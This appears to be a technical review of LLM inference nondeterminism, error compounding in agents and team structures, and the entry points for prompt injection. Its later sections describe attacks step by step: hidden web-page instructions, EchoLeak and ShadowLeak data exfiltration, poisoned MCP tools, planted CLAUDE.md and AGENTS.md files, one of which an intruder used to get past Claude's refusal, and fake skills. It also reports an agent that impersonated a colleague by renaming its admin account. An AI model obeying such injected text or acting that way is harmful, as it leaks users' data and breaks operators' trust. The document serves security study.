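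*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) describes running a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", generating 1,000 tokens each time at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

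Yuan and colleagues attribute varying sums to the unpredictable order in which parallel parts of a GPU finish their work. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for language models, noting that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives identical results every time. It instead attributes the variation to servers processing several users' requests together in a batch, because the GPU adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

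When the Thinking Machines researchers made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change slowed generation. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for other software. In normal operation, 50 trials of one test produced up to 18 different outputs, while in deterministic mode every test produced only one.

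Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware deliberately, so their measurements hold whichever explanation is right. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They tested one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. In bfloat16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems. The length of its response to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

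Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, varied much less, by 1.7 points and 211 tokens. But it could write at most 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the reasoning models, so the difference in length is partly due to these limits. Longer texts also have more chances to diverge. If rounding flips one token in 1,000, independently at each step, two 200-token texts have an 82 percent chance of matching. For 10,000 tokens, the chance is about one in 22,000.

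More precise arithmetic nearly eliminated the divergence. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90 percent of the reasoning model's texts diverged in bfloat16. Only 2.2 percent diverged in FP32, which stores 24 significant binary digits instead of 8. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method, which stores the weights in bfloat16 but computes in FP32, kept divergence below 3.4 percent and used 34 percent less memory than full FP32.

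### Why some tokens flip

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the most likely next word changed between two runs. In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the second, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The gap between the two words' logits was therefore 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could have caused the change.

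Du and colleagues tested whether flips depend more on the size of the error or on the logit margin. They ran TinyLlama, a 22-layer model, on 100 school mathematics problems in bfloat16 and in FP16, which keeps 11 significant binary digits. The texts differed for 59 problems. Late in the network, the average difference between the two runs was 1.02 where the texts diverged and 1.14 at comparison steps where they agreed. The average margin was 0.04 where they diverged and 5.7 where they agreed. The similarity in error size is the useful finding, because it means flips have to happen where margins are small.

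This suggests that software should compute more precisely only where the margin is small. Du and colleagues recalculated the final logits in FP32 whenever the margin fell below 0.001, which happened for about 1 percent of tokens. This raised the share of identical texts from 41 to 63 percent. Recalculating the logits for every token raised it to only 60 percent and took about 2.5 times as long. Their method stopped helping when the GPU handled eight or more requests at once.

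The boundary between two tokens is fragmented very close to a tie. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) moved a prompt's internal representation in Llama-3.1-8B to a point where the top two tokens were almost equal. They then made changes of up to 10^−8 in two directions and recorded the top token at each point on a fine grid. About 16 percent of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens, scattered over hundreds of separate patches. Elsewhere, most tiny steps had no effect because rounding removed them, while a few caused a sudden jump. These stretches of unchanged output are far smaller than the plateaus that form during training.

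### How far the texts drift apart

Two texts can differ and still give the same answer. In Du and colleagues' TinyLlama test, 41 of the 100 texts were identical, but 58 reached the same final number. Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code in the two formats for only 26.2 percent of programming problems, yet both versions passed or both failed on 97.6 percent. But on mathematics, 19 of the same model's 100 answers switched between right and wrong. An average score can hide many such changes. Nine answers were right only in bfloat16 and ten only in FP16, so accuracy was 27 percent in bfloat16 and 28 percent in FP16.

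*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) helps separate the effect of rounding from the effect of reading back changed output. The tests used Soft Thinking, in which the model reads back a weighted mixture of tokens instead of one chosen token. Reducing the batch from 16 prompts to 8 changed the answers to 21 percent of 256 mathematics problems. When both runs read back the same recorded mixtures, only 6 percent changed. Most of the changes therefore depended on the model reading its own output. However, the model solved less than a third of the problems in this set-up, and a more accurate model might change its answers less often. A mixture also passes on differences that would be too small to change a chosen token.

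The same work found that when a model repeatedly reads back its own output, rounding differences grow if the loop never settles and shrink if it settles into a repeating cycle. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the batch layout made the output diverge in all 24 loops that never settled and in none of the 24 that repeated.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, added small random vectors to a prompt's initial vectors and let the model generate text without randomness. The runs moved apart in sudden jumps, as expected if the differences between them grow mostly when a token changes. Jaca and colleagues call this chaos, but in the strict definition, even the smallest differences must grow exponentially. With greedy decoding, a small enough difference leaves a text of fixed length unchanged, unless the top two logits are exactly tied.

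### Typos, wording and format

Unlike a rounding error, a typo changes the prompt's tokens before the model computes anything. A misspelled word may split into more tokens than the correct one, which moves all later tokens to new positions. An extra space or a different list marker can do the same. The change is therefore already large when it enters the first layer, and the generated text stays the same only if the layers reduce its effect on the logits or the margins are wide enough that the model still chooses the same tokens.

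The prompt's overall format also affects accuracy. Du and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics problems was lower with a bare request to solve the problem step by step than with the chat template, the labelled format on which developers train chat models. Qwen2.5-3B solved 11.7 percent of the problems with the bare request.

Rewording a prompt can have a larger effect because it alters what the prompt means. Islam and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which changing the persona, the character a prompt tells the model to adopt, turned 13.78 percent of correct answers into wrong ones. A persona is an instruction about how to answer, so this figure doesn't predict the effect of a typo.

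Any such test also needs to repeat the unchanged prompt. In the Feynman experiment, the most common text made up only 7.8 percent of the runs, so two random runs would differ more than 92 percent of the time. A researcher who added a typo and counted changed texts could easily blame the typo for differences caused by the server. The researcher can avoid this mistake by comparing how many answers switch between right and wrong when the typo is added with how many switch when the unchanged prompt is repeated.

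### From a perturbed image to an instruction

An attacker can make much finer changes to an image than to text, which can change only in coarse steps because every token comes from a fixed vocabulary. A vision-language model, which accepts both, typically cuts an image into patches, converts them into vectors and places these in the same sequence as the text vectors. An attacker who has the model's weights can then use gradients to calculate how each pixel affects the logits. A colour image of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 values to adjust, so many tiny changes can add up, as in an image classifier.

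An attack on a classifier has to overcome one logit margin, but an attack that makes a vision-language model write a chosen sentence under greedy decoding has to give the intended token the highest logit at every position. This gets easier as the sentence goes on, because the model also conditions on the tokens it has already generated. After "The meeting has moved to", for example, a place or a time is likely whatever the image contains.

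If the attacker's sentence is a tool call, the harness may carry it out immediately. An instruction is added to the context, where a model may follow it in a later call. In the Agent Smith attack, described in a later section, a perturbed image spreads from one agent to another.

The numerical perturbation has now become a written instruction. Blurring or compressing the picture earlier might have destroyed the perturbation, but once the model has written the instruction, even deleting the picture doesn't remove the instruction from the context.

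## How ordinary errors compound over many steps and several agents

An agent's own mistakes stay in its context just as an attacker's text does. If an agent misreads a price on its third step, every later step can use the wrong number.

In the simplest model of such errors, every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. An agent then completes t steps with probability p^t. At 95 percent reliability per step, it completes 20 steps only 36 percent of the time. If a check catches 80 percent of the errors and the agent repairs those before it goes on, only 1 percent of steps leave an error behind, and the success rate rises to 0.99^20, or 82 percent.

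Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to some level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, H, the length of task an agent can finish, is about 14 steps when each step is 95 percent reliable, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles H. Raising reliability from 99 to 99.5 percent therefore increases H from 69 steps to 138, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point.

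### What the average reliability leaves out

Agents with the same average reliability per step can finish very different shares of their tasks. If one of the 20 steps succeeds only 40 percent of the time and the other 19 succeed 97.9 percent of the time, the average is 95 percent, but the agent finishes just 27 percent of its tasks. The agent does better if reliability varies between tasks instead. If it never errs on half its tasks and has 90 percent reliability per step on the other half, it finishes 56 percent of them, because its errors are concentrated in runs that would probably have failed anyway.

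Some mistakes are also harmless. If only five of the 20 steps affect the final result and each is 95 percent reliable, the task succeeds 77 percent of the time, and a developer gains most by checking those five steps.

Correlated errors do the most damage when the checker makes the same ones. Suppose an agent makes an error on 5 percent of steps, and half of those errors come from an ambiguous instruction that the checker misreads in the same way. If the checker catches 80 percent of the other errors, it catches only 40 percent overall. The success rate over 20 steps is then 54 percent, compared with 82 percent if the checker caught 80 percent of all errors.

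### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether reliability stays constant, using a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning.

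All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn against the model's own previous total, so that an old error didn't count twice. Accuracy by this measure still fell over time, whereas the constant-reliability model predicts that it would stay the same.

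The fall could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than on turn 1, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy dropped further as the share of planted errors rose. They call this effect of errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a run of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

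Using larger models didn't solve the problem. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as more planted errors appeared in it.

Self-conditioning raises an agent's error rate only after its first mistake, so it can't lower the chance of a flawless run. It matters in tasks where the agent can recover from mistakes, because it creates more mistakes to catch. Suppose an agent's error rate is 1 percent until its first mistake and 5 percent afterward. Over 100 steps, it has a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes, the same as an agent whose rate stays at 1 percent, but it makes about 2.5 mistakes on average instead of 1.

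Reasoning removed the effect in the models that Sinha and colleagues tested. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step or to verify its own answers did not remove the effect. Deleting the earlier turns helped, but an agent can do without its history only if something else stores the results it needs.

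Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 added 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120, while large models answering without reasoning failed beyond six. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 additions. Adding numbers is very different from most agents' work, in which they choose among many actions and several plans may be correct. But Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including WebShop, a simulated online shop.

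### Errors that agents don't repair

The 82 percent in the opening example depends on agents repairing most of their errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such repairs in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They had Claude read each run in full and record where the error began, what contradicted it and how the agents responded.

The typical error began 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run's length. In 72 percent of runs, a message or tool output contradicted the error before the failure, but no agent acted on the contradiction in 88 percent of those runs. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

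These figures don't show how often agents repair their errors in general, because the sample contains only failed runs. A run in which an agent fixed its mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out. The annotations also depend on one model's judgment. In 37 of the 88 runs that had human labels, Claude put the origin of the error earlier than the step people had marked as decisive. Part of that gap is expected, because the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which can come after the error first appears.

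Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough to repair only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo what it has done elsewhere, and an agent that resumes from an old checkpoint may make the same payment twice.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would have let it ask again, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

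### Sharing work among agents

Adding agents can raise or lower the error rate, depending on how they share the work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives the example of three agents that each write part of a program and make an error 10 percent of the time. If any error spoils the program, it fails 27.1 percent of the time. A reviewer who catches half of the errors reduces this to 14.3 percent. With n agents whose errors are independent, the failure rate is at most n times one agent's error rate, or n(1 − d) times if a reviewer catches a share d of the errors.

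If all three agents instead do the same job and a majority vote picks the answer, the vote can go wrong only when at least two of them err. This happens 2.8 percent of the time if their errors are independent.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four ways of organising a team of agents. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the most capable being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six benchmarks include financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Every structure used the same prompts and tools, and each team as a whole had the same amount of computation as the single agent.

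The table gives averages over all the benchmarks. The failure ratio is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, calculated here from the success rates.

| Structure | Who exchanges messages | Success rate | Turns | Failure ratio | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Nobody; a program joins the outputs | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
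| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | Each agent with an orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | Each agent with an orchestrator and some peers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The averages combine tasks with very different results. On financial analysis, a centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent because its members could investigate separate questions at the same time. On Minecraft planning, where each action depends on the one before, every team did worse than the single agent, which had a success rate of 56.8 percent. The teams' rates ranged from 17.0 percent (independent) to 34.6 percent (hybrid). In one centralised run, one agent looked up a recipe, a second checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did any crafting.

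The best-supported finding is that teams of agents help less, or do harm, once a single agent can solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. The comparison is less informative about independent agents in general, because the program that combined their outputs only joined them together, without comparing them or taking a vote, so it couldn't remove errors.

### Two measures of error amplification

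People often quote this work as showing that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These numbers can't be ratios of error rates, because the single agent failed on 53.4 percent of tasks, so a team that failed on every task would have a ratio of only 1.87. Banu nevertheless describes them as such ratios, and the abstract's wording makes it easy to think that teams fail that many times as often.

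Kim and colleagues define two measures. Task-level amplification is the ratio of failure rates, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3, though the averages in the table give slightly lower ratios, from 0.98 to 1.18. Trace-level amplification uses the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work results from coordination failures. The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level values.

It is harder to say what the trace-level measure captures. Independent agents have the highest value, even though they exchange no messages and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures for them in their error classification. These agents took only 58 percent more turns than a single agent, so their value of 17.2 can't be the increase in total work. The measure also didn't help to predict success once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination (p = 0.658). Kim and colleagues conclude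 that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between structures better than the spread of errors does.

The effects are smaller when measured by factual errors, in line with the failure ratios. Independent agents made 4.6 percent more factual errors than a single agent, while agents in structures that let them check each other made 22.7 percent fewer on average.

### Errors that grow or shrink along a chain

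Counting failures treats every error as equally bad, but an error in a number has a size, and later steps can enlarge or reduce it. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, model a chain in which each agent should apply a rule τ to the number it receives. Agent t produces

x̂_t = τ(x̂_{t−1}) + η_t

where η_t is that agent's own random error, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the rule multiplies small differences by a, the total error e_t follows

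e_t ≈ a e_{t−1} + η_t

and its variance after t steps is

σ² (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(t−1)))

Old errors fade if a is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, as with rounding errors in a network's layers. After 12 steps, the typical error is 1.5σ for a = 0.75, 3.5σ for a = 1 and 19σ for a = 1.25. A later section applies an epidemic threshold, which similarly separates growth from decay at 1, to instructions that spread between agents.

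Parks and Alharthi assume that τ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so no step enlarges an existing error. If k agents carry out each step and the system averages their answers, the standard deviation of the new error falls to σ/√k. Four agents per step should therefore halve the error that builds up along the chain.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a 12-step arithmetic task, running each arrangement 100 times. The chain used one agent per step. In the star, four agents made proposals and a judge decided. In the mesh, four agents read each other's proposals, revised their own and voted. The total error over all 12 steps averaged 2,094 for the chain, 1,184 for the star and 1,241 for the mesh. The chain's total was 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the mesh's, fairly close to the predicted factor of 2.

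This result contradicted the paper's original forecast, which was based on the successor representation. This matrix adds up every route by which one agent can influence another, giving longer routes less weight. Its largest eigenvalue is 1 for the chain and 10 for the star and the mesh, which suggested that the chain would be the most stable. Parks and Alharthi explain that the eigenvalue describes how an existing disturbance spreads, whereas most of the chain's error came from new mistakes at each step.

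Averaging helps less when agents make the same mistakes, as copies of one model may. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With four agents, the standard deviation falls by 21 percent instead of 50 percent when ρ = 0.5, and doesn't fall when ρ = 1. By this formula, the measured ratio of 1.77 implies a correlation of about 0.09, above the limit of 0.06 that Parks and Alharthi report.

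The agreement with the model may be partly coincidental, though, because neither team averaged its answers. The judge in the star could recalculate the answer from scratch, and a vote in the mesh could discard a wrong number.

The task also breaks the assumption about the Lipschitz constant. Its rule multiplies the number by 1.25 if it is below 70 and by 0.75 otherwise, then makes further adjustments that also depend on the branch. With the task's other number, the level, set to 5, an input of 69.95 becomes about 97, while 70.05 becomes about 44. The difference grows from 0.1 to about 53 in one step. This growth factor increases without limit as the two inputs approach 70 from opposite sides, so the rule has no finite Lipschitz constant.

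Parks and Alharthi also measured how much the final number changed when they added 15 to the starting number. It changed by 238 on average in the chain, nearly 16 times the original disturbance, and by 444 in the star. Some of the change in both cases comes from random sampling, since the model ran at a temperature of 0.8 and two runs from the same starting number would also have differed.

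## Where injected instructions enter an agent

An injected instruction must come from outside the agent, in something the model reads. The channel that brings it in is its entry point. Entry points differ in what an attacker must control, when the agent reads the text, how long the text lasts and how much authority the text usually has.

| Entry point | What the attacker must control | When the agent reads it | How long it lasts | Usual trust |
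|---|---|---|---|---|
| User message | An account, or software that acts for the user | At the start of a turn | The conversation | High |
| Web page | A page, or part of one, such as a comment | When it opens the page | The session, and again on each visit | Low |
| Email or document | Often just the ability to send or share it | When a task or search brings it up | Until someone deletes it | Low, though it may sit beside private files |
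| Tool output | Some of the data the tool returns | After the tool call | The session | Low to medium |
| Tool description | The server that offers the tool | Before its first action | Until someone removes the tool | High |
| Retrieval database | A document in the database | When a question matches it | Until someone deletes it | Medium, as reference material |
| Long-term memory | Something the agent saves as a note | In later sessions | Until someone deletes it | High, as the agent's own record |
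| Configuration or skill file | A file in the working folder, or a skill the user installs | At the start of a session, or when a task needs the skill | Until someone deletes it | High |
| Image | The picture's pixels | When it views the picture | As long as the picture, or text based on it, stays in the context | That of the channel it came through |
| Message from another agent | That agent, or something it reads | When the message arrives | The session | Often high |

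The last column describes common practice, though products differ. Assigning text low trust is also weak protection, because Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh its label.

An injected instruction gives the attacker more chances if it stays where the agent will read it repeatedly. If an instruction works 5 percent of the time, that is its chance of working on a web page the agent opens once. In a configuration file the agent reads at the start of 40 sessions, its chance of working at least once is 87 percent, assuming the sessions are independent.

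### User messages

In direct injection, the attacker is the user and can try again after a failure. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) built a small team of agents on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and gave one of them a secret key. A single request to ignore confidentiality and reveal the key failed in all five trials, but repeating the request up to 15 times worked in three of five.

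An attacker can also forge a user's request. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. A click could start any of nine built-in tasks, and the software didn't check that a person had clicked. Another browser extension could therefore fake the click and, without supplying any instructions of its own, have the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar.

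### Web pages

People and agents often read different versions of the same page. A browser follows the page's style rules, which can move a sentence off the screen. An agent may instead receive the source text, where the hidden sentence looks like any other. Qiao and colleagues put an instruction in an invisible element of a page and asked a simple agent to summarise the page. Without safeguards, the agent adopted a new role in 49 of 50 trials.

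Attackers already hide instructions for agents in public websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, the attackers disguised a page as the documentation of a Python library and hid text in it instructing coding agents to fix an error by sending $3 to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet for a licence key. The attackers had raised their sites' ranking in search results, so they didn't have to know which agents would visit.

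Zscaler ran its own agent on the sites with 26 language models, and four of the models made the payment. The second site impersonated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model did when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

Sometimes an attacker can exploit instructions that a site's owner wrote in good faith, without changing the page. Many sites now publish a file called llms.txt, which helps AI agents read the site. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a search of 6,214 domains that found 120 such files naming software packages or web domains nobody had registered. An attacker would only have had to register a missing name. The researchers registered some of the names themselves and published packages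 that would contact them when installed. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came in less than an hour.

### Emails, documents and retrieval

Anyone who knows an employee's email address can usually get text into a company's mailbox. Aim Labs used this route in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that it demonstrated in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the steps in *EchoLeak*. The attacker emails an employee instructions worded like an ordinary business request, and Microsoft's injection filter misses them. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot's search brings the email into the context along with private data. Copilot's answer then includes an image URL containing some of that data. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker.

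The employee has to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email, but doesn't have to click anything. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production system, though the leak was a demonstration by researchers. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before its public disclosure in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

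The same work describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that used visually hidden instructions in an email. The agent could read the user's Gmail and browse the web. The instructions told it to put inbox data in a web address and visit it. The request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might have no record of it.

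EchoLeak depended on retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. An attacker has to get a document into the collection, and the document has to match a user's question. It may go unread for months, but it can reach every user who asks about its subject.

An agent writes its own long-term memory, so an attacker usually has to reach it through another entry point, such as a web page that gets the agent to save a note. The harness can then load the note into later sessions, when the page is no longer in the context. Unless the harness records its source, the note looks like something the user said or the agent worked out.

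### Tools and MCP servers

Many agents connect to outside tools and data through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A supplier runs an MCP server, which might offer tools for searching a calendar or editing code. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a specification of the inputs it accepts. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) explains that all three go into the agent's context before it does anything.

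An attacker can often write part of a tool's output without controlling the tool. GitHub, for example, lets outsiders report problems in public projects and propose code changes. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes tests in which the coding agent Cursor blocked a command planted in a problem report but installed a malicious package from a proposed change.

To poison a tool's description, an attacker has to run the server that provides it or break into that server. The description can then affect an agent that never calls the tool, because the text is already in the agent's context and can contain instructions about other tools. The supplier can also change a description after the user has approved it. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the 28 July 2026 revision of MCP shifted security enforcement from the protocol to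 developers and the systems they run.

The security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22 percent of the MCP servers Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16 percent contained code that runs as soon as someone installs or imports the software. For skills, which are packaged instructions for agents, the figures were 26 percent and zero.

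The 22 percent is a share of flagged servers only, so it doesn't show how common injections are among all MCP servers. If Ox had flagged one server in 100, for instance, it would have found injections in 0.22 percent of the total. Ox also benefits commercially if the problem looks large. Check Point, another security company, found security problems in 40 percent of 10,000 MCP servers, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, but that figure isn't limited to injections.

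Ox found that 82 percent, presumably of the flagged servers, were already malicious in the first version it saw. Checking a tool for changes since its approval would not catch these.

### Configuration files and skills

Configuration and skill files exist to give an agent instructions, so an attacker who can write one doesn't have to trick the agent into treating data as instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. ETN describes how an intruder used this while breaking into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies. Claude refused to help at first, so the intruder added instructions for penetration testing, the authorised testing of a system's defences, to the file. Claude adopted them in all later sessions. Over 34 sessions, the intruder's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands.

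In October 2026, Forever Security reported a similar file aimed at somebody else's agent. Its software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious package, and it traced the instruction to a file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. AGENTS.md is the OpenAI Codex equivalent of CLAUDE.md. Nobody knew how the file had arrived, but Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that a website can save a file there without a click or permission. Operating systems prompt the user before running a downloaded program, but they have no such check for plain text.

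In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90 percent of attempts. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. In the tests, Codex first changed its own settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders also ran the attacker's command. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file that redirected the agent's traffic, including the user's login token, to a server they controlled. This worked about half the time. The two rates aren't a direct comparison of the products because the attacks required different actions.

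The route depends on people starting agents in the Downloads folder, which seems to be common. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of Forever's customers do so at least sometimes and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. A quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so an agent could visit the page that saves the file.

A skill lets users add instructions to an agent that somebody else wrote. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* defines a skill as a folder with a file of instructions for a particular task, sometimes with code and reference documents. Skills are harder to monitor than MCP tools. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) points out that a company can log what an agent sends to a tool and what comes back, but the effect of a skill's text depends on the rest of the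 conversation.

Attackers have copied existing skills and later added code that steals passwords and keys. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of these copies was downloaded 1.7 million times, which may include repeat downloads by the same users. Checking skills before installation doesn't reliably stop this. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company AIR made a harmless fake skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's count, reached 26,000 agents.

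### Images and other agents

An image can carry an instruction as written words or as a perturbation that makes the model write the instruction. An attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights to use written words. The image may arrive on a web page, in an email or from another agent, and the receiving agent usually trusts it as much as other material from that source.

Messages between agents can look just like messages from the user. Qiao and colleagues built a group chat in which agents received the user's messages the same way they received each other's. If an agent there treats every message as a request, an attacker who has misled one member can make requests of that agent with the same authority as the user.

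An attacker can also join a group of agents by advertising a new agent. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for cooperation between agents from different developers, each agent has a card with its name, description and address. Qiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and a Gemini model 106 flight-booking requests and a set of agent cards to choose from. When one booking agent's description repeated the same text three times, the models chose that agent 89.6 percent of the time on average. A malicious agent could therefore use a longer description to attract users' requests, without giving any model an instruction.

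### Success rates in a six-agent system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, compares 14 ways of attacking a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. One agent retrieves company filings, and others run calculations, analyse the results, check regulatory compliance and write the output. An orchestrator assigns the tasks and combines the results. The attacker controls some of the material the agents read, but not the agents themselves.

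Paul and Nandy wrote 50 attack texts for each method and revised those that failed in early rounds. An attempt counted as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted role. Every agent's system prompt included an instruction to reject unauthorised requests.

| Route | Attack texts | Methods and their success rates | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through user input | 150 | Overriding the orchestrator's instructions 22%, imitating system text 18%, changing the task midway 16% | 19% |
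| Indirect, through tools | 200 | Retrieved documents 48%, responses from outside services 44%, tool descriptions 42%, extra fields in tool outputs 38% | 43% |
| Between agents | 200 | Instructions in an agent's answer 36%, imitating system messages 34%, long messages that crowd out instructions 28%, redirected requests 26% | 31% |
| Cascading, through the orchestrator | 150 | Sending tasks to the wrong agent 32%, corrupting the combined result 28%, preventing the work from ending 24% | 28% |

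Indirect injection probably does have the highest rate, but the smaller differences between attacks may be due to chance. A rate of 48 percent measured over 50 attempts has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The overall rates for attacks between agents and attacks through the orchestrator are too close to rank.

Each rate is also the highest that Paul and Nandy found across GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024. Reporting the highest result raises the rates even when the models are equally vulnerable. If each model had a true rate of 40 percent and the results varied independently, the highest of the three results would average about 46 percent with 50 attempts per model. Newer models may respond differently.

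Paul and Nandy report that four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one attack. They list four agents as specific targets: the orchestrator and the retrieval, code and analysis agents. They list the compliance and output agents only under two methods that could target any agent, so the result may partly reflect which agents the attacks targeted.

Cascading attacks succeeded less often than indirect ones, but Paul and Nandy argue that each success does more damage. Suppose a tool output tells the compliance agent to approve every request. The orchestrator passes the approval on without rechecking it, and the later agents work from an approval that looks genuine. An attacker who controls the orchestrator's decisions can also send sensitive work to an agent without the right safeguards, or keep a compromised job running.

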